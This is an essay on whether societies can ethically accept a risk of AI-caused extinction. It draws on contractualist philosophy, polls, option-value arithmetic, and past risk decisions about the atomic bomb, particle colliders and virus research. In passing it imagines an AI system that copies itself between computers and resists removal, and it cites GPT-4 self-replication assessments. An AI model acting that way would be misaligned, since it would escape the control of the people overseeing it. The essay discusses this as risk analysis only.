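Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if they approved superintelligence in an election, the other 96% would have had no say. A worldwide vote would be fairer, but nobody could hold one, and many governments don't allow free elections even at home. A treaty is more realistic, though a dictator's signature would count as the agreement of the people he rules. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports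 a survey in which more than half of both American voters and AI experts wanted treaties and other international bodies to manage the risks of advanced AI. About 26% of the voters and 15% of the experts preferred technology companies.

Future people can't vote, but we can still ask whether they would have good reason to object, as they would to a power plant that will leak radiation long after we are dead. This is harder to answer for AI, because decisions about AI will affect which people are born. Someone living badly in an AI-run world might never have existed if we had chosen differently, so they could hardly say that our choice made them worse off. And if AI kills everyone, there will be no later generation to object. Voters today can give weight to future people, but they can't consent on their behalf.

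### Judging a risk before or after the outcome

Contractualist philosophers replace actual consent with a hypothetical test. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. We compare the strongest complaint that any one person has against each option, without adding up complaints from different people, so one person's death outweighs any number of other people's headaches.

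This is straightforward when we know who will be harmed. With a risk, the strength of a complaint depends on whether we judge it before the outcome is known (*ex ante*) or after (*ex post*).

Suppose air travel exposes each of ten million people to a one-in-a-million chance of death, but saves each of them an hour. For someone with forty years left, that risk shortens life by an average of 21 minutes. Judged beforehand, everyone gains 39 minutes and nobody has reason to complain. But we should expect about ten deaths, and the chance that nobody dies is

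(1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about one in 22,000. Judged afterwards, each victim has lost forty years so that other people could save an hour. No passenger's complaint about a slower journey comes close to that, so we should ban the flights.

*Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) reports that the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford raised this problem for aviation in 2003. *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (Fried, 2015) argues that if contractualists judge an activity after its results are known, they must forbid nearly every useful one, because somebody will eventually die from it. It also argues that judging activities beforehand usually leads contractualists back to adding up harms and benefits across people, which they set out to avoid.

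Johann Frick defends judging beforehand with an example that Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, examines in detail. A virus will kill a million children unless we give all of them the same vaccine:

| Vaccine | What happens | Strongest complaint beforehand | Strongest complaint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one leg paralysed | Certain paralysis of a leg | Paralysis of a leg |
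| 2 | Each child has a 0.1% chance of dying and is otherwise unharmed | A 0.1% risk of death | Death |
| 3 | 1,000 children, known in advance, die and the rest are unharmed | Certain death | Death |

Frick would choose Vaccine 2. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 10, life with a paralysed leg might be worth 8 to Ann, one of the children. Vaccine 1 would then give her 8, and Vaccine 2 would give her an average of 9.99. The same is true of every other child, so we can tell each of them, including the thousand or so who will die, that we did what was best for them given what we knew. Someone who judges the choice by its outcome would prefer Vaccine 1, because with Vaccine 2 it is practically certain that at least one child will die.

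Most people would probably agree with Frick about a risk of 0.1%. But on the same numbers, Vaccine 2 would stay the better choice for each child until its risk of death reached 20%, when we would expect it to kill 200,000 children.

Judging beforehand can also justify using people. Suikkanen describes a rule that would pick a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments against their will. Everyone might expect to benefit from such a rule before the draw, but it is plainly wrong. (Scanlon rejected judging beforehand for this reason in 1998, though he later came to favour it.)

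Rüger objects that Frick's view gives too much weight to whether we know who the victim is. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. You must choose whether he kills the person in the weak box or leaves the other 25 with a minor disfigurement, which lowers their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, Frick's view requires you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected wellbeing is 9.62 if one is killed and 9.52 if 25 are disfigured, so Frick's view allows you to let Zeta die. It is hard to see why opaque glass should make that acceptable. Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harm people actually suffer and the risks they have to live with.

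### What this means for AI

Judging a decision before anyone knows the outcome doesn't necessarily protect people who never agreed to the risk. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise cures a patient who has one year left, giving her twenty. She would live 18 years on average if we go ahead and one year if we refuse, so she loses 17 years if we refuse. Jeb, who has forty years left and wants nothing from AI, loses an average of four years if we go ahead, so the patient has the stronger complaint. Jeb's could still prevail if exposing someone to harm is worse than failing to save someone, as many people believe, or if the patient could get the cure without taking the same risk.

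Judging afterwards ruled out the flights because somebody was almost certain to die, but a 10% chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance that AI kills nobody. If only near-certain victims count, we would have to ban a technology that is almost certain to kill ten people but could allow one that might kill everybody. Counting every possible victim in full, however unlikely the harm, would forbid even crossing a street. Contractualists who judge afterwards therefore need another principle for cases where either everyone dies or no one does.

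Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and asks what could override it. A greater total benefit isn't enough, because some people could then gain at others' expense. But if every risk had to benefit each person exposed to it, car traffic would have to stop, since a stranger's driving doesn't benefit me. Hansson would instead consider the person's whole situation and allow the risk if it belongs to an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to that person's advantage. In traffic, for example, drivers accept the risks they impose on each other.

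The encyclopedia suggests a similar reply to Jeb. He gains nothing from planes, but he gains from living in a society that lets people, including him, follow their own way of life. This reply is convincing for a small risk but much less so for a 10% risk of death, which is a lot to accept in return for being left alone to farm. Under Hansson's rule, someone in a poor country would also have a good complaint if they faced the same risk of extinction as an AI company's shareholders but received little of the benefit. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* considers compensation for routine risks, but compensation can't settle that complaint after an extinction.

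### What people say when asked

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement didn't define strong buy-in, but American polls suggest it is a long way off. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. Another poll, reported in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026), found that a large majority support a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

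Support for stopping AI development depends on what other options a survey offers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options, and 30% of respondents wanted to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

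More people support conditions on AI development than a ban. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. About eight in ten Americans want AI kept under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Voters surveyed for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) said companies should build the most powerful systems only if people can shut them down. Most people seem unwilling to let the companies decide for them, since 74% in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

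These results don't show what probability of extinction people would accept. The closest question comes from a poll that Public First carried out for Politico in September 2026, reported in Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). It found that 43% of Americans would accept falling behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37% would take the risk in order to lead. In the same poll, 63% thought there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but only 48% supported a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk and didn't support one. We can't turn this into an acceptable probability, because "moderate" may mean 1% to one person and 30% to another.

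Häggström guesses that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in order to live to 1,000. He may be right, but he has no data. A useful survey would have to state the benefit, the alternative and the probability, and include people outside the rich countries. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* shows that people in Britain are concerned as well as Americans, but the two countries together have about 5% of the world's people.

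### The case against waiting for consent

Nobody asked every pedestrian before allowing cars on the road. Electricity companies didn't get consent from everyone who would breathe the smoke from their power stations, and vaccine researchers didn't get it from everyone who might catch a virus that escaped from a laboratory. Most of us are glad to have these technologies, and we probably wouldn't have any of them if they had required unanimous consent.

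This is a strong argument against a universal veto but a weaker one against collective consent. Voters could respond to road deaths by demanding speed limits and seat belts, and to smoke by demanding cleaner power stations. Although they consented late, they could still change the terms. People could respond the same way if AI caused limited accidents, but not if it caused human extinction.

Refusing to build AI also has consequences for people who didn't agree to them. If superintelligence would have cured a patient with a year to live, a majority that votes against it has decided her fate too. Fried describes a conflict between freedom of action and freedom from expected harm that no rule can remove. Anyone who demands consent for building AI therefore has to explain why stopping it doesn't also need consent. The usual answer is that we need permission to endanger people but not to leave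 them as they are. That is reasonable when a company wants to release one more product, but harder to accept if a long ban would lead to millions of deaths. Even then, the patient's interest is a reason to give her a say, but it doesn't entitle an AI company to speak for her.

Majorities can also be badly informed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 400 American voters and 120 AI experts to rate 18 risks from AI, and the voters judged the risks both more likely and more harmful. The survey can't show who is right. Experts may play down dangers they help to create, and only 120 of the 8,000 experts invited agreed to take part.

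The Condorcet jury theorem, a classic defence of democracy, shows how much a majority's reliability depends on what voters know. If 10,001 people judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time when each person has a 51% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time when each has a 49% chance. Voters who all follow the same news don't judge independently, so a large majority may be much weaker evidence than it looks.

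Experts' greater knowledge is a good reason not to settle the probability of extinction by a vote, but it doesn't determine how much risk is worth taking. A patient can refuse surgery without knowing more medicine than the surgeon, although the surgeon has to explain the risks before asking for consent.

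## Does it matter that extinction is permanent and would strike everyone?

Voters could demand seat belts after seeing road deaths because most voters were still alive. Air travel became safer in much the same way. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022, making flying about 39 times safer. Arnold Barnett, who co-wrote the study, credits better technology, training and the work of safety agencies, though the study measured the trend and not its causes.

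Those agencies learn a great deal from crashes. International rules require the country where a plane crashes to investigate, as the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, explains in *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. The only aim is to prevent similar accidents, so investigators don't assign blame.

The de Havilland Comet, the first pressurised jet airliner, shows what this learning requires. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing 35 people. De Havilland then modified the fleet to cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested" as a cause, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. Nobody had considered metal fatigue in the fuselage. Flights resumed in March, and 16 days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

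Investigators then submerged a Comet's fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate flights. It burst at the corner of a squarish window after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights. De Havilland's own test fuselage had lasted 16,000, but the company had first put it under twice the normal pressure, which happened to strengthen the metal around the windows. Afterwards, British rules required manufacturers to run fatigue tests on a cabin they hadn't already used for strength tests.

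Finding the cause of the Comet crashes took wreckage, spare aircraft, a fleet that could stay on the ground, and people to do the work. After human extinction there would be no investigators. The Comet's engineers also needed a second attempt, because another plane broke up after they had fixed everything they could think of. Anyone who expects developers to prevent an AI catastrophe by foresight alone expects them to do better on their first attempt than the Comet's engineers did.

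### Could smaller AI failures teach the same lessons?

The obvious reply is that AI can fail without killing everyone, and people will learn from the failures they survive. Gans (2024) goes further, arguing in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that it can be best to adopt a technology faster if its harms appear only when people use it, because people learn nothing about those harms by waiting.

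Suppose an AI product brings benefits worth 1 a year, but has a 40% chance of also doing harm worth 3 a year. On average, its first year is worth 1 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.2. If that year reveals whether the product is harmful, we can keep it only if it is harmless, so the second year is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The two years together are worth 0.4, so the trial is worthwhile even though we expect the first year to do more harm than good. If we couldn't withdraw the product, the second year would also be worth −0.2, and we shouldn't start.

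Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend gradual adoption instead. According to Gans, this is because their model lets society learn as time passes, even without using the technology. Whether society has to use a technology to learn about it depends on the harm. We may have to use chatbots to find out how often they mislead patients, but a laboratory can test before release whether an AI model helps people make weapons. Gans mostly discusses harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which leave people alive to respond.

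Smaller failures can prepare us for a catastrophe only if they resemble it and people interpret them correctly. Investigators may have misread an early warning about the Comet. In May 1953 one broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing 43 people. The Indian inquiry blamed the storm, which is still the official cause, but British officials couldn't rule out that the crash shared a cause with the later one off Elba. De Havilland's fatigue test misled the company because the test fuselage differed from the ones in service. Tests of today's AI could mislead us too, if more capable systems fail in different ways.

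The failures would also have to come early enough for people to learn from them. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes a scenario based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. The total risk of catastrophe is 75%, and three quarters of that risk comes in the last three months. If these assumptions are roughly right, people would have very little time to learn from the most relevant failures.

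### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that a simple comparison of average benefits leaves out a drawback of irreversible choices. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a piece of land. If you preserve the land this year, you can still develop it next year, but you can't undo development. If you will know more next year about what the land is worth, you lose the chance to use that knowledge by developing it now.

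To apply this to AI, suppose that acting now has a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 500, and that waiting reduces the gain to 90.

| Choice | If AI is safe (90%) | If AI is dangerous (10%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Wait, find out which it is, then decide | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then act | 90 | −500 | 31 |

The information is worth 81 − 31 = 50, because it lets us avoid the loss. If X is the value of acting after the wait and doing nothing is worth zero, the general formula is

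E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0),

where E means the average. The result can never be negative, because someone who has the information can always ignore it. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk. A person who cares only about averages, and rejects the extra caution in Buchak's theory, should still pay to keep an option open.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it greatly reduces the gain or teaches us only a little. With full information, waiting is better than acting now as long as the gain stays above about 44. If research has a probability q of exposing a real danger and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 31 + 50q, which exceeds the 40 from acting now once q is above 18%.

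Reversibility matters just as much. Suppose we could act now and, if AI proved dangerous, shut it down after losing only 50 instead of 500. Acting now would be worth 90 − 5 = 85, slightly more than waiting. People who think we could always switch AI off are therefore right to see less value in delay. They and the people who want to wait disagree largely about whether we could always switch it off.

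Delay gains nothing if it can't reduce our ignorance, as OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out. For the same reason, Bostrom's waiting times are short when safety research achieves little. In Gan's scenario, the final model's risk would be about 57 times a proposed monthly limit. Safety research would have to halve that risk nearly six times. At 2.9 months per halving, this would take about 17 months even if developers devoted all their computing power to it, which is feasible if rivals' progress allows a year's delay on top of the original 18 months. But nobody has measured how productive this research is, and if it were only half as productive as assumed, no schedule could meet both the limit and the deadline.

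### Risks that add up over many releases

Whether to wait also depends on how often we would take the gamble. As Häggström warned, taking Aaronson's 2% risk with every new model would bring the total risk above 50% by the 35th release, if the risks were independent. Keeping the total at 2% over 35 releases would require limiting the risk from each to about one in 1,700.

Risk also accumulates under a monthly limit. The AI Futures Project gives the example of capping the existential risk from each leading company at 1% a month. Over a year, that cap would allow a risk of about 11% from one company and about 30% from three, if their risks were independent.

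Real releases are unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the way companies build AI has a basic flaw, which gives every release a 20% chance of causing extinction, and that without the flaw there is no danger. The first release still carries a 2% risk. But the total risk can never exceed 10%, however many releases follow, because there is a 90% chance that the flaw doesn't exist. Each safe release is also evidence against the flaw. After ten safe releases, the chance of a flaw falls to about 1.2%, and the next release carries a risk of only 0.24%.

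That reassurance depends on the models being alike. If each one is more capable than the last, a good record with weak models may be little evidence about a strong one. If the risk started at 2% and doubled with every release, the cumulative risk would pass 50% with the fifth release.

The cause of the danger also matters. Gan distinguishes the danger of operating a model for another month from that of making it more capable. If only gains in capability are dangerous, dividing one large advance among ten small releases needn't make it ten times as risky. A fixed limit per release could then be far too strict, and in the case of doubling risk it wouldn't allow a second release at all. To choose a sensible limit for one release, we have to decide how much total risk to accept and work out how the releases are related.

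### Is killing everyone worse than the sum of the deaths?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater.

With today's population, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more. Counting only those deaths, the second war is 1% worse. But the first war would leave 80 million survivors who could rebuild, and their descendants might live on Earth for a very long time. The second war would prevent those descendants from existing. Häggström cites Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future people, over a million for everyone alive now.

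The comparison assumes that the survivors would recover. If they had only an even chance of doing so, the first war would already destroy half of that expected future, and the two differences would be about equal. A catastrophe that leaves survivors can therefore be nearly as bad as extinction if they are unlikely to recover.

Even on a person-affecting view, extinction might be worse than the sum of eight billion deaths. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we do would lose its point if we knew humanity would end soon after our own deaths. Someone who has spent decades on medical research or a family farm usually hopes their work will outlast them, and extinction would defeat that hope for everyone at once.

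Häggström has some sympathy for counting future generations but calls it an "impractical detour" in arguments about AI. He sees no need to argue about people a million years from now if AI may kill us and our families within a few years. Counting future generations doesn't automatically lower the acceptable risk, because they would also gain if AI helped humanity survive longer or live far better.

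### Taleb's argument about ruin

Some writers think such calculations are pointless when the harm would be unrecoverable. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that if an action might cause irreversible harm on a global scale, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe, and that the people who want to act must provide the evidence. Taleb and colleagues accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local, recoverable harms.

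They start from two kinds of statistics. No adult weighs more than ten average adults, so one person makes little difference to a crowd's total weight. But one person can own more wealth than the poorest two billion people together. Deaths in car crashes behave more like weight, since one crash doesn't set off thousands of others, and last year's toll is a good guide to next year's. Deaths from a new virus can behave more like wealth, because one outbreak can kill more people than all the previous ones combined.

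By this reasoning, we shouldn't be reassured that cars kill far more people than AI does. If an AI system could copy itself from computer to computer and resist removal, we couldn't use its past death toll to put an upper limit on the damage. A plane crash stays local, so even an accurate comparison of yearly deaths would leave out the main difference, which is whether the harm can spread. Taleb and colleagues also class small-scale nuclear energy as a local risk, because its dangers are well studied and don't spread worldwide. They don't class genetically modified crops as local, because the crops can spread and breed with wild plants.

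Critics have mostly attacked the example of genetically modified crops. Parrott Lab, a plant science laboratory at the University of Georgia, accuses Taleb and colleagues of ignoring biological realities. In Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs*, the risk writer David Ropeik complains that their case for ruin rests largely on speculation. Taleb and colleagues told a biologist, in *Response to review by Trevor Charles*, that they were not doing a statistical analysis of biological data. They accuse such critics of a "carpenter fallacy", which is roughly the mistake of treating the carpenter who built a roulette wheel as the expert on its odds. The statistician Gelman (2015) liked this reply. But the odds change if the carpenter built the wheel crooked, and whether a modified gene can spread and cause a global famine is partly a question for biologists.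 Likewise, we need evidence about AI systems to know whether one could spread beyond our control.

An opinion piece in Daily Maverick (2019) compares the principle to jailing people on suspicion until they prove their innocence. This is a weaker objection than it sounds, because courts presume innocence on the view that jailing an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one, whereas with extinction, as Price argued, missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm.

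The mathematics is a bigger problem. Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it lasts forever, so any probability of ruin above zero outweighs every possible benefit. That would forbid even crossing a street. They answer that some risks are practically zero, but that requires a threshold, so we still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. And if refusing AI also leaves some chance of extinction, both choices have infinite expected harm and we can't use the rule to choose between them.

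Their other argument is that repeating any small risk of ruin eventually makes ruin certain. This holds if the risk stays the same. If the first release carried a 2% risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would stay below 4% however many releases followed. The argument is a good reason to insist that risks keep falling, but it doesn't show that we may never take a small risk of ruin.

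### When refusing AI is also irreversible

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Waiting causes irreversible losses too, since people die before a cure arrives and a temporary ban might become permanent. Aaronson accepts a 2% risk partly because AI might save us from other dangers that could destroy humanity. The OECD describes a similar conflict over climate change, where acting early may waste money that can't be recovered and acting late allows irreversible warming.

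Suppose that, in the earlier example, waiting reveals whether AI is safe but also exposes us to another disaster, with a loss of 500, that AI would have prevented. Waiting is still better than acting now as long as the chance of that disaster is below about 7%. If research has only a 30% chance of revealing a danger in AI, the limit falls to about 1.1%. Someone who wants a delay therefore has to show that it would teach us enough to justify the risks we run in the meantime. The same applies if a delay might close off AI for good. With full information, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of losing AI forever is below about 51%, but with a 30% chance of revealing the danger, that limit falls to 13%.

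### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

A catastrophe that would be bad enough can dominate an expected utility calculation even if it is very unlikely. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If we include Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people, the figure rises to ten billion. By the same calculation, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save an expected 10,000 lives, so we should prefer it to saving 9,000 people today for certain. Almost nobody would accept that, and anyone who can invent an unlikely path to extinction could use the same reasoning to demand our money.

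Häggström compares such cases to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. He takes the 8,000 expected deaths seriously but doesn't think the number is decisive on its own.

One solution is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. But a million independent risks of that size would give a 63% chance of catastrophe, so we would have to combine risks before deciding whether to ignore them. Another solution is to put an upper limit on how bad an outcome can be. Beyond that limit, the loss of more future lives would make no difference, which would also weaken Parfit's argument that the last 1% of deaths matters most.

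This is a serious problem for people who would stop AI over any conceivable chance of extinction, but it matters much less for the estimates people quote. Even the superforecasters' 0.38%, or about one in 260, means an expected 30 million deaths among people alive today. A chance that large is worth taking seriously without an argument like Pascal's wager.

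## How were comparable risks from nuclear technology, particle colliders and virus research handled?

Scientists and governments have already had to decide whether to risk a catastrophe. Physicists tested the first atomic bomb although some had worried it would set the atmosphere on fire, and later physicists built colliders that critics feared might destroy the Earth. Virologists have made viruses that could start a pandemic if they escaped. Nuclear power can't kill everyone, but several countries have turned against it while still burning coal, which kills far more people. To compare these cases with AI, we need to know who gained, who was in danger, whether anyone could undo the harm, how good the estimates were and what people decided.

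### Could the first atomic bomb have ignited the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction among nitrogen nuclei in the air. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, worked through the problem. He recalled finding such a reaction "just incredibly unlikely" in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

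Such a fire can spread only if each newly heated patch of air produces more energy than it loses. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the calculation in August 1946. They found that hot air would always radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. At the most extreme temperatures they considered, the air lost only about 1.6 times as much energy as it gained, but no bomb then planned could heat the air that much. They still recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

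Häggström compares this to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI judged that the model probably couldn't yet replicate itself and gather resources, but called for more research. In both cases the project went ahead. The comparison is a little unfair to the Manhattan Project, because Teller and his colleagues wrote their report a year after the first test and were considering much larger bombs as well. Bethe says he was completely certain before the test that the air wouldn't ignite. Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken", but by 1991 he was calling the idea "absolute nonsense".

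In the 1959 article that made Compton's three-in-a-million limit known, Pearl Buck also reported that the calculated chance of catastrophe was slightly lower. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, nine times smaller.) Buck's number is probably worthless as an estimate. Nothing in the 1946 report could have produced such a figure, and Bethe said Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. According to Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Bethe called the number "far, far too large" in 2000 and suggested that Compton had made it up.

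But Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, points out that Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article, although it made him look as if he had gambled with humanity. If Compton did say that a three-in-a-million risk was acceptable, he was accepting about 7,000 expected deaths, since about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. He told Buck it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, so he was weighing the danger against losing the war to Hitler, but Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test in July 1945.

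The Allies stood to gain from the test, while the whole world shared any risk and had no say. The decision is defensible because physicists understood the mechanism well enough to show why it would fail. Weapons designers did make serious mistakes about more ordinary questions. Ord and colleagues describe the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

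### The safety reviews for particle colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. After a reader of Scientific American asked whether it might create a black hole, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied in a letter that this wasn't credible. He mentioned another possibility, the strangelet, a hypothetical speck of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but his letter prompted many questions from the media, as Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts.

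Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to report on the risks of its collider. They finished by the end of September and saw no reason to delay the collider. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that a delay could have helped CERN, Brookhaven's European rival.

The panel's main argument was theoretical. A strangelet could destroy the Earth only if strange matter were stable, small lumps of it survived long enough to matter, the collider could make them, and they had a negative charge. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised version of the report by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, gives reasons to doubt each condition.

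The panel also looked at the Moon. Cosmic rays have been striking it for billions of years, causing collisions similar to those in RHIC, and it hasn't turned into strange matter. The Moon's survival rules out only fairly large risks. If dangerous strangelets were just common enough that we would expect cosmic rays to have made one on the Moon by now, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. On the panel's most pessimistic assumptions, strangelets that common would give RHIC a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the Earth over its ten-year life.

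### Kent's objection to the collider bounds

Kent multiplied these upper limits by the six billion people then alive. A limit of 1 in 100,000 allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. A group working for CERN had calculated a stricter limit of 1 in 50 million, which allows up to 120. Kent argued that nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so that limit isn't reassuring by itself. The leader of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

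The first version of the Brookhaven report described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, the panel removed such remarks and wrote that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new approval based on the revised report.

Kent then asked what limit would be consistent with other safety rules. British guidelines for radioactive waste aimed to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. For an accident that would kill six billion people, the same number of expected deaths implies a limit of roughly one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) a year. That is about a hundred times stricter than the limit we got by extending ONR's target for nuclear accidents. Counting future generations would lower Kent's limit to 10⁻²².

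Kent concedes that these limits leave out the experiment's benefits, which might include life-saving discoveries. The argument about 120 deaths is stronger because it uses what people would accept for this particular experiment. Kent also stresses that the limits show how large the risk could be without contradicting the observations. They are not estimates, and the true risk may be zero.

So Kent and the physicists could both be right. The observations about the Moon were too weak to show that RHIC was safe, but theory gave very good reasons to think it was. Kent's lasting point is that someone should have decided how much risk was acceptable before anyone did the calculations, with help from people who had no stake in the experiment. Some of those involved at CERN and Brookhaven had suggested accepting any risk smaller than that of a huge asteroid impact, which is around one in a billion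 a year. Kent objected that a company that killed 10,000 people a year couldn't excuse itself by saying that everyone dies anyway.

### From RHIC to the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) revived the fear that a collider could create black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) traces how the case for its safety changed. In 1999 physicists thought colliders couldn't make black holes. New theories then suggested they might, and in 2003 CERN's reviewers answered that any black holes would quickly evaporate, as Stephen Hawking had predicted. But nobody had observed this evaporation, so in 2008 CERN's physicists also had to consider what would happen if the black holes lasted.

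*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) begins by arguing that Earth has survived cosmic-ray collisions equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. This argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might fly straight through the planet, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. The review therefore also considers white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. If such black holes were dangerous, these stars would not have lasted as long as they have. The review concludes that there is "no basis for any conceivable threat".

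Four of the five reviewers worked in CERN's theory division, and one of them, John Ellis, later called the result of the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". That is a poor way to run a review, but the revised argument was better than the old one. Ord and colleagues praise the underlying research for making several arguments for safety, since the evidence from stars still counts if the theory of black hole evaporation is wrong.

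"Probing the Improbable" argued that the Large Hadron Collider needed more safety analysis. If we would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, then the chance of disaster given such a flaw must be below 0.15%. Nobody had shown that it was. This standard seems too demanding. Even if the argument about black holes were mistaken, we would have no particular reason to expect one to destroy the Earth.

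Mistakes did turn up, however. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, noticed that we can't infer much from the Earth's survival, because nobody would be here to ask if it had been destroyed. They used the ages of planets to correct for this and put the risk from colliders at less than one in a trillion a year, but *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* argues that their correction contains a fundamental error.

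According to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), the American judge Richard Posner proposed a federal board in 2004 that could forbid experiments posing an undue risk to human survival. Congress never created one. Both colliders went ahead, and physicists, who had the most to gain from them, made the decisive judgments about safety.

### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

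Virologists have much less theory to rely on. In 2011 two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. They hoped to learn whether the virus might start a pandemic naturally and which mutations to watch for.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated the danger of such work in 2014:

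1. American high-containment laboratories had recorded four accidental infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year.
2. Models suggested that an infected worker would have a 5% to 60% chance of starting an outbreak that spread around the world.
3. Multiplying these gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the research.
4. If the virus infected between a quarter and a little over a third of humanity, and killed 1% to 60% of those infected, the expected toll would be between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

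Even the lowest figure is far higher than the 120 deaths that troubled Kent. Ten laboratories doing this work for ten years would have a 1% to 10% chance of causing a pandemic.

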